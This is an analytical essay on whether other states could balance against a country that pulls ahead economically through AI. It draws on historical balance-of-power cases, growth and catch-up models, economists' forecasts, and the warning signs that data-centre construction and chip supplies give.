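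East Asia's history is the closest parallel to having a dominant economy next door. In his chapter of the book, David Kang uses records of tribute, ships and silver exports to describe a stable hierarchy with China at its centre. Its smaller neighbours mostly accepted a subordinate rank and traded. Vietnam fought off a Chinese occupation in the 1420s, but no regional coalition formed. If China led in AI and asked its neighbours for little beyond deference, this history would be a reason to doubt that they would all resist.

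Rome and Qin also had a handicap that an AI leader would not, because they had to govern the people they defeated and raise taxes and soldiers from them to grow stronger. A country that pulled ahead through AI could grow at home.

Some scholars have responded to these findings by claiming less for balance-of-power theory. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon thinks that at most a "weak" version of it might survive, and that researchers should try to explain balancing rather than assume it. That also seems the right starting point for studying how states would respond to an AI-driven growth gap.

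### After 1991

The United States after the Cold War is the closest modern parallel to an AI leader because it had a large lead in both wealth and technology. In a 1993 article, the political scientist Christopher Layne predicted that this lead would soon prompt other states to counterbalance it. He pointed to two earlier periods with one dominant power, France from 1660 and Britain from 1860. In each, new great powers had appeared within about fifty years, and he expected new ones to appear again between 2000 and 2010. The British example is weaker than the French one because Germany and the United States had many reasons to industrialise that were unrelated to Britain.

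In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Layne wrote of his and Waltz's predictions, "Obviously, these predictions were wrong." He gave three reasons. Second-rank powers had felt pressure to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan, the only plausible counterweights, all had serious problems at home. And a state that is already dominant is harder to balance against than one that is still rising.

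The third reason is the most worrying for the race with AI. Layne still thought the underlying argument was right and that China's rise might gradually be proving it. But, like Waltz, he conceded that the theory cannot predict when a balance will form. William Wohlforth, whom he was answering, holds that beyond some threshold the strongest state has so much power that the burden of balancing against it becomes prohibitive. If so, the members of a coalition that starts too late will refuse to bear that burden, and *p* falls as the leader grows.

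The growth gap of the 1990s was small by the standards of AI scenarios. From 1990 to 1998, the American economy grew by 27%, the European Union's by 15% and Japan's by 9%, or about 3.0%, 1.8% and 1.1% a year. Other countries could easily tolerate this gap, and many governments thought the best response was to copy the American economy or sell to it. Their behavior then is only modest evidence of how they would react to an economy growing at 20% a year.

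Some analysts argued that states had begun to engage in "soft balancing", using diplomacy, international institutions and limited security cooperation to constrain the United States without forming a military alliance. They most often cited French, German and Russian opposition to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Brooks and Wohlforth examined this case along with Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, Russia's partnerships with China and India, and closer military coordination within the European Union. For each, they asked whether American power explained governments' behaviour better than economic interests, regional security, disagreement over a particular policy or domestic politics. They found no evidence that governments were reacting to American power.

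This test is demanding, because a government can have several motives at once. It is still the right test, since allies quarrelled with Washington long before 1991. In the decade after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought gold from the US Treasury to undermine the dollar-based monetary system. The main European allies also refused to help in Vietnam, but none of these governments was trying to form a coalition against the United States.

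Layne describes two other responses that are harder to dismiss. In "leash-slipping", states that do not fear an attack by the dominant power still build up their forces so that they can run their own foreign policy. In economic prebalancing, states close the economic and technological gap first and leave the arms race for later. He thought China was prebalancing, and that it spoke of a "peaceful rise" because its leaders feared the United States might act before they were ready.

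Twenty years later, the results support parts of both sides' arguments. NATO grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 by 2024, so many more states joined the leader than combined against it, often because they feared Russia, as Levy and Thompson's account would suggest. China and Russia signed a friendship treaty in 2001 and have since held many joint exercises, but the treaty does not oblige either to defend the other. The counterweight Layne had expected did arrive, but years late and through China's own growth, not through a coalition. Lind (2024) compares countries with the recognised great powers of the past and concludes that the world is bipolar again.

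It is hard to say how much of that growth was balancing, since China wanted to be rich for its own sake and grew largely by trading with the United States. If a country can catch up only by trading with the leader, the leader can slow it down by restricting access to its technology.

### Which kind of power would an AI leader be?

None of these studies covers AI, so they apply to it only by analogy. Levy and Thompson argue that whether states combine against a leader depends on the threat it poses to their territory and political systems, not on the size of its economy. An AI leader could have features of both a threatening power and an economic one.

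| Feature of the AI leader | Resembles | Response to expect from other great powers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is far away and claims none of their territory | Sea power | Little fear, and alliances with it against nearer rivals |
| It sells AI services, medicines or machines that they want | Sea power | Efforts to join its market and keep access |
| It grows at home, without conquest | Sea power | Delay, because nothing has been attacked |
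| It could disable their armed forces, including nuclear ones | Land power | Rearmament and coalitions, perhaps an attempt to stop it first |
| It could coerce their governments at home, through cyberattacks or control of AI systems they depend on | Land power | Resistance from those still able to resist, submission from some others |

The last two rows matter most, because they would remove the reason great powers tolerated rich trading states. Britain could ruin a rival's overseas trade, but it could not easily replace the government in Berlin or Vienna. If AI gave the leader that kind of power, its distance and lack of territorial ambition would reassure other governments much less. They would have to rely on its good intentions, which can change with an election or a new leader.

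The leader can also use its exports for coercion, for example by threatening to switch off the AI that runs another country's hospitals or power grid. Some governments would respond by buying from several suppliers or building their own systems, much as Layne's leash-slippers built their own forces. Others might decide that they depend on the leader too much to risk a quarrel.

Sea powers were also less restrained towards weak states than towards strong ones. Levy and Thompson's claim about sovereignty covers only other leading powers in the more developed regions. China had one of the world's largest economies in 1839, but it lacked Britain's industrial weapons. Britain, then the leading trading power, defeated it in the First Opium War, took Hong Kong and forced it to open five ports. No other great power came to China's aid, and France and the United States soon obtained similar privileges.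 A large enough lead in AI could put today's great powers in China's position, and middle powers would reach it first. Sea powers' record of peaceful relations with other great powers comes from periods when those powers could still fight back.

The naval record and the years since 1991 both suggest that if the United States led and kept trading with its allies, most of them would stay with it, leaving China to balance mainly by itself. If China led, the European record suggests more resistance, but the East Asian record suggests less.

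Middle powers could complicate this if they pooled their strength and became a third great power. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, argues that in systems of three great powers the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest, which would put the bloc on China's side against a leading United States. He bases this on three little-studied cases, one of them the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great's empire. Three cases are a small sample, and they offer little evidence about a leader that is across an ocean from the bloc and is also its main customer and protector.

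The leader's exports and growth, which make it tolerable to other states, would probably be visible for years before anyone knew whether it could disarm a rival. During those years, it would often be sensible for each government, acting alone, to trade with it. If Wohlforth's threshold exists, the leader could cross it while it still looked like a trading power.

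## How fast could AI open a growth gap?

If other economies kept growing at 3% a year, an economy that produces a quarter of world output would have to grow by about 28% a year to outproduce all the others combined within five years, or about 9% a year to do so within twenty. Most economists expect American growth of around 2.5% a year, or 3.5% if AI advances very quickly. At 3.5%, the leader would need more than two centuries to outproduce the others, and at 2.5% it never would. Forecasts of much faster growth assume that machines come to do nearly all work, including physical work. Even then, the gap would stay open only if other countries were slow to copy the machines.

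### Why a lead might widen

Tom Davidson's Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest starts from how economies grow today. Output has doubled roughly every thirty years, and countries that grow steadily at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. If the American economy is eight times as large as Britain's, it will still be eight times as large after a century of such growth.

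AGI could change this by letting a country use its output to add labour. Today, a country that gets richer can build more machines but cannot quickly add workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the last. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend part of its output on chips and robots that do the work of additional people. These would produce more output, which would pay for more chips and robots.

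This loop alone would make growth fast but steady, since twice as many robots would produce twice as much and the growth rate would stay where it was. For the rate itself to rise, some of the new labour has to do research that makes each robot cheaper or more productive. Davidson expects the two loops together to make growth superexponential. He illustrates it with a simple equation,

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

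where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* is a constant. An economy that follows this equation grows at the rate *kY*, so doubling its size doubles its growth rate, and the larger of two economies pulls away.

Suppose that two blocs begin with outputs of 55 and 45, neither trades with the other or copies from it, and *k* is 0.001.

| Year | Output of larger bloc | Output of smaller bloc | Growth rate of larger bloc at that moment | Growth rate of smaller bloc at that moment | Larger bloc's share |
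| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55 | 45 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 122 | 82 | 12% | 8% | 60% |
| 15 | 314 | 138 | 31% | 14% | 69% |
| 18 | 5,500 | 237 | 550% | 24% | 96% |

The larger bloc gains only five percentage points of world output in the first ten years and more than twenty-five in the last three. Under the equation, the bloc's output becomes infinite a few weeks into year 19, which is impossible in a real economy, so the last row shows only the direction of change. Davidson accepts that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with almost everything. He thinks it plausible that AI labour and physical infrastructure could both double within weeks at the limits of technology, but notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

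### What the leader would need

The equation assumes that each country lives off its own output. Once countries trade, the leader or its bloc needs the majority of world output described earlier. Davidson finds it plausible that AI would give the United States that majority. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he says that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. Multiplying the current American share of a quarter by eight would give 200%, so he seems to be multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The comparison favors his argument, because Britain started from a very small share, took generations to increase it, and never produced much more than a tenth of the world's output.

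The leader would also have to manage without other countries' products. American chipmakers rely on ASML, a Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave shares of world output unchanged and the United States still ahead. The United States could also use the threat of a break to bargain for better terms, or it could separate gradually and grow more slowly without shrinking.

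This step depends on the losses being equal. Suppose the leader produces 60 of the world's 100 units of output, and the break cuts its output to a fifth while the rest of the world's falls only to a third. The leader then produces 12 units and the rest of the world 13.3, so the leader has lost its majority. Davidson does not claim to know who would lose more. The answer probably depends on whether the others can do without the leader's AI for longer than the leader can do without their chips and minerals.

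Davidson finds a third objection, copying, much more convincing. Countries behind the frontier can imitate technology that the leader has to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for decades. AI seems easy to imitate. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model on training techniques that American companies had developed. OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, with a graph of how performance rose with computing time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a company's AI can also train their own models on its output.

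He expects physical production to spread as well. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, and AI labour is worth most when combined with them. American AI systems would tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and those robots would build the next generation there. If several American companies competed to sell this service, German manufacturers might keep most of the profit. If such sales were banned, the American companies would lose much of their revenue and Chinese rivals might take the business.

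A company with a monopoly could change this by charging so much that most of the gains came back to America, buying up factories abroad, or instructing its AI not to help foreign firms copy the new machines. Some of the technology might also be too complex to copy without comparable AI, although that advantage would shrink as others' AI improved.

By the end of the essay, a majority of world output is not enough. The leader or its bloc must also accept lower output for a time, coordinate tightly, and try hard to stop diffusion. That would be difficult for the United States, because American companies compete with one another, and excluding fellow democracies would make Americans poorer and offend many of them. Davidson sees two ways around these obstacles. The one he thinks most likely is a breakaway by the United States and its allies together. The other is that a small group seizes power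 in Washington and uses obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy.

The members of a successful bloc would also have to trust each other. If 51 of 100 equal players can combine to leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country can use its government to stop part of itself from breaking away. He is unsure whether diffusion would keep a US-led bloc from passing 90% of world output.

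### Overtaking times

How much time the others would have depends on the leader's growth rate. Let *L* be the leader's share of world output, *C* the coalition's share, and *g*ᴸ and *g*ᴿ the yearly growth rates of the leader and the rest. The leader's output passes the coalition's after

ln(*C*/*L*) / (ln(1 + *g*ᴸ) − ln(1 + *g*ᴿ)) years.

This is the earlier formula for a coalition's time limit, with the critical ratio *R* set to one. In the illustration below, the leader starts with 25% of world output and everyone else grows at 3%.

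| Leader's yearly growth | Years to pass all others combined (75% of world output) | Years to pass a coalition with 50% of world output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| 15% | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| 30% | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 1.7 | 1.0 |

If the warning comes only when the growth begins, a leader has to grow faster than about 9% a year to outrun a worldwide coalition that takes twenty years to form, and faster than about 28% to outrun one that takes five. For a coalition with half of world output, those thresholds fall to about 7% and 18%.

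The others can gain little time against a leader growing at 30% through modest, ordinary increases in their own growth. If they grow at 5% instead of 3%, the leader still passes them all in 5.1 years, a delay of five months. If the leader grows at 10%, the same improvement delays this by about seven years.

The starting share matters more. The American share of world output is a quarter at market exchange rates but nearer 15% at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Starting from 15%, passing everyone else combined at 30% growth would take 7.5 years. Market rates better indicate what a country can buy abroad, including imported chips, while purchasing-power parity better indicates what it can build with its own workers.

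These times assume that growth jumps overnight to its new rate and that nobody else learns how to match it. Both assumptions probably overstate how fast the leader would pull ahead.

### When the others follow late

Suppose the leader's growth jumps to 30% and the others reach the same rate after a delay of *D* years. During the delay, the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's grows by a factor of 1.3/1.03, or about 1.26, each year. A two-year delay raises the ratio from 0.33 to 0.53, and the leader's share of output settles near 35%. A five-year delay raises the ratio to 1.07, and the share settles near 52%. If *D* is less than the 4.7 years in the table, the rest of the world keeps more than half of output, however long the fast growth lasts.

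If growth is superexponential, the shares do not stabilize. A lead gained during the delay would keep widening unless trade and copying limited it, so even a two-year delay could matter a great deal, depending on who traded with whom.

Adoption-lag models make the same calculation with gradual growth. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, applies one to poor countries in *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). It notes that income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today, because the Industrial Revolution reached Mali late. The underlying technical note, Latham-Proença's *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), sets out the mechanism.

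The model treats an economy as many tasks, and a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine does it more cheaply than a person. Machine costs fall steadily, so the automated share of tasks rises along an S-shaped curve. In Latham-Proença's central case, the rise takes fifteen years, and growth at the frontier goes from 2% to 18% a year. A poorer country follows the same curve some years later, because its wages are lower and its machines cost more to finance, power and maintain. If *B* is the eventual rise in growth and *D* is the lag, the delay divides the poorer country's income by *e*^(*BD*), which is 4.95 when *B* is 0.16 and *D* is ten years.

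The ten-year lag is based on a study by Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri of 25 technologies in 139 countries. Slow adopters got the internet and personal computers about six years later than fast adopters, and mobile phones about eight years later. Latham-Proença adds a few years because countries also differ in how heavily they use a technology once they have it. Average use in non-Western countries was 47% of the Western level.

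He counts China as part of the frontier, so his ten-year lag does not describe the countries most likely to balance. But his formula works for any lag, and the table below applies it to a leader that starts with 25% of world output. The table assumes that all other countries have the same ordinary growth rate as the leader and get the same AI boost later.

| Lag of the others | Leader's final share if machines take over half of the tasks people do now (growth reaches 7.7%) | If they take over three quarters (12.1%) | If they take over all (18%) |
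| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 27% | 29% | 31% |
| 5 years | 31% | 36% | 43% |
| 10 years | 37% | 48% | 62% |

The leader passes half only with both full automation and a ten-year lag. This happens about sixteen years after the automation wave begins, because growth speeds up slowly. The frontier economy grows at about 4% in year five and 12% in year ten. If its growth had jumped straight to 18% while the others stayed at 3%, passing half would have taken eight years.

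Latham-Proença's formula for the lag also shows how a leader might lengthen it. The lag equals the time machine costs take to halve, multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the other country's cost disadvantage. With a halving time of three years, a tenfold disadvantage gives a lag of ten years. Rich countries such as Japan or Germany have high wages, good power grids and plenty of engineers, so their natural lag should be short. If the leader restricted exports and so doubled what AI machinery cost them, the lag would be three years. Even with full automation, the leader would need seven years to reach half of world output, and to hold these countries back that long it would have to make the machinery about five times as expensive.

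A faster fall in costs shortens all these lags. If costs halved every year and a half, the same restrictions would give the leader half as much time. Latham-Proença points out that this makes a very fast takeoff hard to reconcile with a very long lag. This reasoning doesn't apply to a complete embargo, because a country that cannot buy the machines at any price has to learn to make them.

The model omits trade, capital flows, migration and the ownership of AI companies, any of which could widen or narrow the gap. The historical lags come from tractors, telephones and the internet, which countries adopted for ordinary commercial reasons. A government that feared for its independence would pay more to catch up, though it might still lack the electricity or the skilled workers. The model also has no mechanism that closes the gap afterwards. Coefficient Giving describes four possibilities for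 what happens next, in which the gap stops changing, fades as the boost wears off, explodes, or closes because the followers grow faster.

### Whether growth could be that fast

The same task model shows why automating nearly every task matters so much. If machines do a fraction *f* of tasks, doubling the number of machines multiplies output by 2^*f*. Output rises by 41% when *f* is a half and by 87% when *f* is 0.9, and it doubles only when machines do every task. The remaining tasks limit the gain because doing more of one task cannot make up for skipping another.

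Growth at that point is *sq* − *δ*, where *s* is the share of output the country invests, *q* is the yearly output from one unit of machinery and *δ* is the rate at which machinery wears out. The 18% comes from a 2024 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who set *q* at 0.5 and *δ* at 0.10. Their economy ends up investing 56% of its output, so it grows by 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.18, or 18% a year. With the same *q*, a country that invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its machinery to wear each year would grow at only 7.5%.

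So a leader with full automation would still have to divert output from consumption on a scale usually seen in wartime or in the fastest-growing Asian economies. China already invests around 40% of its output, which gives 15% growth in the same calculation. Returns on investment would be much higher in an automated economy, and Americans might choose to save far more than they do now. But if they did not, China could grow faster than the United States with equal or slightly worse technology.

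According to Trammell and Korinek's review of the economic theory, fully automating production would sharply raise growth even if people still did the research. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. A country could therefore be far ahead in AI research for some time while its economy grew at an ordinary pace.

The most aggressive recent result weakens that reassurance. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study an economy in which research in one sector helps the others and higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, machines take over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and the economy reaches a singularity,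 a point at which growth has no upper limit, within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The quickest coalition in the earlier table also took about six years, by its longer count. But much of the sceptics' doubt is about whether automation will advance that fast.

Buildings and machines take time to copy. In his essay, Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion and guesses that physical capital would double in about a year just after AGI. That matches the 100% row of the overtaking table, where the leader needs less than two years. He also considers whether one company with $1 trillion of equipment and a nine-month lead could outgrow the world. It would have to double its equipment every month. He bet against this, but added that it might be more plausible if AI had first improved its own software. No industry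 has ever doubled its whole stock of factories, mines and power stations in a year, so even the one-year doubling time is a guess about machines that do not exist.

### What economists expect

Few economists expect anything like this. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected estimates from 2023 to 2025 of how much AI will add to yearly growth. They range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points, but most lie between 0.2 and 3.

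The lowest estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT. He combines estimates that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the American economy and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. Saving about 27% of the labour cost on each raises productivity by at most 0.71% over the decade. His method is clear and easy to update, but the result depends heavily on the 20% and 23% figures, which reflect what AI could do and what firms would pay for when he wrote in 2024. It also leaves out any speeding-up of research. The highest estimate comes from a model by the research group Epoch AI, in which machines automate most tasks and world output grows by 30% a year by 2035. Its lead developer, Ege Erdil, says he does not expect average American growth of 30% over the next ten years.

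For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was growth of about 2.5% a year, half a point above the usual official projections. The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 under that scenario was 3.5%. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, an article for investors, reports that the AI experts' figure was 5.3%, and that the American economy grew by an average of about 4% a year in the postwar boom.

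The overtaking formula shows what these forecasts would mean if the leader grew at each forecast rate from the start and everyone else grew at 3%.

| Forecast for the United States | Yearly growth | Years for the leader to pass all others combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists, all things considered | 2.5% | Never |
| Economists, rapid AI progress, 2050 | 3.5% | About 230 |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress, 2050 | 5.3% | About 50 |
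| Top of the economists' 80% range, rapid AI progress, 2050 | 7.0% | About 29 |

Even the last of these would give a coalition more time than most of the historical ones needed. If the rapid scenario happens, there is about a one-in-ten chance that growth exceeds the upper limit of 7%. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of that scenario gives a little over 1%. This crude figure leaves out fast growth that begins after a slower start, but it gives an idea of how unlikely economists think the dangerous cases are.

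The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, summarises the economists' reasons in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and shortages of energy and chips would limit how many a country could build at once. Ageing populations, trade wars and political instability would also hold growth down. Several economists doubted that a rich country could sustain growth of 10% or more, since none ever has.

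Forecasters disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues found that this explained more of the variation in long-run forecasts than beliefs about how fast AI would improve. The rapid scenario includes robots that can work in any home or factory as cheaply and reliably as people. In models of full automation, such machines produce growth of 18% or more, while the typical economist forecasts 3.5%. Some of the difference arises because the economists were told that the scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or social habits might delay its use. The rest arises because economists trust the historical record over the models. Neither is a good guide to a technology of this kind, since the record contains no machine that could replace workers in general and the models leave out regulators, strikes and planning disputes. Economists have been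 right about every earlier technology, but a state deciding whether to balance cannot assume that they will be right about this one.

Karger and colleagues also cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments for explosive growth and gave it roughly even odds of happening by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

### What has happened so far

The American economy grew by 2.4% in 2025, according to the survey team's summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). This is below the 3% assumed for the rest of the world in the illustrations above, so on these figures the leading AI economy is not yet gaining on the others combined.

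The White House nonetheless sees a possible parallel with the Industrial Revolution. In January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) raised the question of whether AI could bring a second "Great Divergence", the historians' name for the gap that opened between industrial economies and the rest. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of that year's Economic Report of the President, repeated the question in April. Neither answers it directly. The January paper says that machines able to do all human tasks would bring explosive growth, and cites a 2001 estimate by Robin Hanson of 45% a year, but it leaves AGI outside its scope.

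It lists nine estimates, but they don't all measure the same thing. Hanson's 45% is a yearly growth rate. The others are total gains in output, most of them over about ten years, including 7% from Goldman Sachs and 20 to 45% from a paper for the Bank for International Settlements. Spread over a decade, a 7% gain adds 0.7 points a year to growth and a 45% gain adds about 3.8. Adding 3.8 points to ordinary American growth would give roughly 6% a year, and at that rate the leader would need nearly forty years to pass everyone else.

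The council's strongest evidence of an effect is that AI-related investment added 1.3%, at an annual rate, to American output in the first half of 2025. It says this seems to rule out the lowest estimates. But the estimates by Acemoglu and others measure what AI adds to productivity, while spending on data centres shows only what companies hope it will add. The council concedes in a footnote that the 1.3% counts the investment before any productivity gains. Railway construction also raised output while it was under way, whether or not a given line later made money.

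The paper also compares growth in the countries of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, with growth in the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies. From late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, growth averaged 2.5% in the Pax Silica countries and 1.1% in the G7. This is poor evidence that AI has opened a gap. The United States and Japan belong to both groups, and many things besides AI made these economies grow at different rates. Pax Silica includes Qatar, for example, which is rich in gas.

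A small growth gap can still shift a lot of power if it lasts. The European Union's share of world output, at purchasing-power parity, fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025, by the council's figures, and an average growth gap of less than two points a year was enough to cause this. AI may add to such a gap between America and its allies. The blog Conversable Economist reports estimates by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that AI will add between 0.2 and 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth in the G7 over the next decade. Cunningham notes an earlier version in which the gains in several G7 countries were up to half smaller than in the United States and Britain. If one country gained 1.3 points a year and another 0.65, the difference after ten years would be about 7%, and no ally would reconsider its alliances over that.

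Poorer countries may fall further behind. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, compares 16 industries in 56 economies and finds that advanced economies gained more from generative AI. It measures growth between 2022 and 2023, when few firms had used the technology for long, so the pattern may partly reflect other advantages of countries with educated workers and good digital networks.

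The models themselves have spread quickly. The council cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that seven countries had a model among the world's top 200, and that Israel, the last of the seven, was 11 months behind the United States. Open models, which anyone can download and run, have generally trailed the best closed ones by months. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, but low-income countries accounted for less than 1%.

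These lags measure how soon someone else has a comparable model, not how soon a country has the data centres to run millions of copies or the robots for them to direct. The United States had about three quarters of the AI computing power in the council's data in May 2025. Firms also take time to adopt AI, even at the frontier. By September 2025 only about 10% of American firms used it to produce goods or services, up from less than 4% two years before. A leader could also lengthen the lag by keeping its best models for its own use, because rivals would then have no outputs to learn from.

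The outcome could depend on how long countries take to use a model in production once they have it. Suppose again that the leader's growth jumps from 3% to 30%. If other countries matched that growth a year later, which is about how long they have taken to match the leader's models, the leader's share of world output would rise from 25% to 30%. If they took six to eight years, as slower countries did with the internet and mobile phones, its share would rise to between 57% and 68%.

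## How much warning would other states get?

Other states would probably see a large rise in the leader's computing power one to three years before it happened. They would see faster economic growth only after it had begun, and they might get no warning of hostile use. Earlier warning lowers *s*, the time at which the threat becomes visible, in the inequality *s* + *F* < *T*, but it helps only if governments act on it.

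### What outsiders can see

Companies train and run the most capable AI in data centres that use as much electricity as cities. San Diego, for comparison, uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest working site in November 2026 was Amazon's campus for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, whose computers could draw about 1,037 MW. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was second at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third at 824 MW. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in the spring of 2028.

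Analysts find large AI data centers through company announcements, permits and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains that cooling equipment is especially hard to hide, so analysts measure the chillers and cooling towers from above to estimate how much power the computers inside can use. These estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time.

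The growth has been regular enough to extrapolate. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months since 2019, while their cost and power needs had doubled every year. The largest in March 2025 needed about 300 MW. Extending the power trend from there would have predicted about 950 MW in November 2026, a little below the actual figure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for power every ten months. Sites already under construction could keep the computing trend going until early 2028.

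Spending plans are public too, because large American companies report them to shareholders. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In January the four planned to spend at least $640 billion over the year, and by October they planned to spend $720–740 billion. The January plan was 11 to 14% below the October one, but it still gave other states a fair idea of the year's spending. Some commitments extend much further into the future. Google's parent, Alphabet, had promised $924 billion in future purchases and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Bank of America's estimates of 2027 spending by the largest cloud companies go as high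 as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

### How far ahead the signals come

A government that watched power contracts would often get the longest notice. Electrical Contractor, an American trade magazine, reports that the wait for a grid connection has grown from 12 to 18 months in 2022 to four years or more, and large transformers take two to four years to arrive. Epoch AI found in 2025 that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from groundbreaking to reach a gigawatt. An observer who noticed a building only when its roof was finished would still get some warning, since Epoch AI assumes that fitting it out takes another 150 days.

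The table below uses five sites from a list that Epoch AI compiled in June 2026, so the later dates are forecasts.

| Site | First listed, with no working computers | First working capacity | Months between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 |
| Goodnight (Google) | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| Stargate UAE (G42, for OpenAI) | June 2025 | December 2026 | 18 |
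| Cedar Rapids (QTS) | January 2025 | November 2026 | 22 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | December 2024 | January 2028 | 36 |

The middle figure is eighteen months, which is probably too low. Companies choose land and order equipment before a site appears on any list, and they need time to train and test a new model after the site opens. Construction also tends to run late. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Wisconsin site to be complete by September 2027, but a year later it expected spring 2028. It had also forecast that in 2026 Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips (the usual unit of comparison), but late that November it put the figure at 1.1 million.

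Some of these signals are false alarms. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and plans elsewhere have met local opposition. The Abilene expansion went ahead with Microsoft as its owner and user, so the construction was a good guide to future capacity but not to who would have it. A data centre's location can also be a poor guide to who uses it. The fifth-largest is in Malaysia, and customers in other countries can use such sites remotely.

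An American lead would be easier to detect early than a Chinese one. Most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States, where companies publish accounts and local authorities publish permits. Pilz and colleagues attribute 15% of the computing performance in their data to China, but the data cover only 10 to 20% of the world total, and they think that Chinese owners may have become more secretive. By September 2026 Epoch AI's coverage had risen to an estimated 44% of global AI compute, and it could estimate from outside that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

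Chips are easier to hide than buildings. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was found to have made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei, which had ordered them through a Chinese proxy company. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the dies gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s. That is roughly a fifteenth of the world total for January 2026 reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Even when outsiders know how many chips China has, they may not know what it uses them for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers.

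### Progress without new buildings

Outsiders can tell from construction how much computing power a company will have, but not how well the company will use it. Better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes limits on AI research as well as on chips. Under its draft treaty, inspectors would find chips through supply records, power use and intelligence work. To detect forbidden research, the treaty relies more on interviews and whistleblowers, because a few people can develop a new algorithm without constructing anything visible to satellites.

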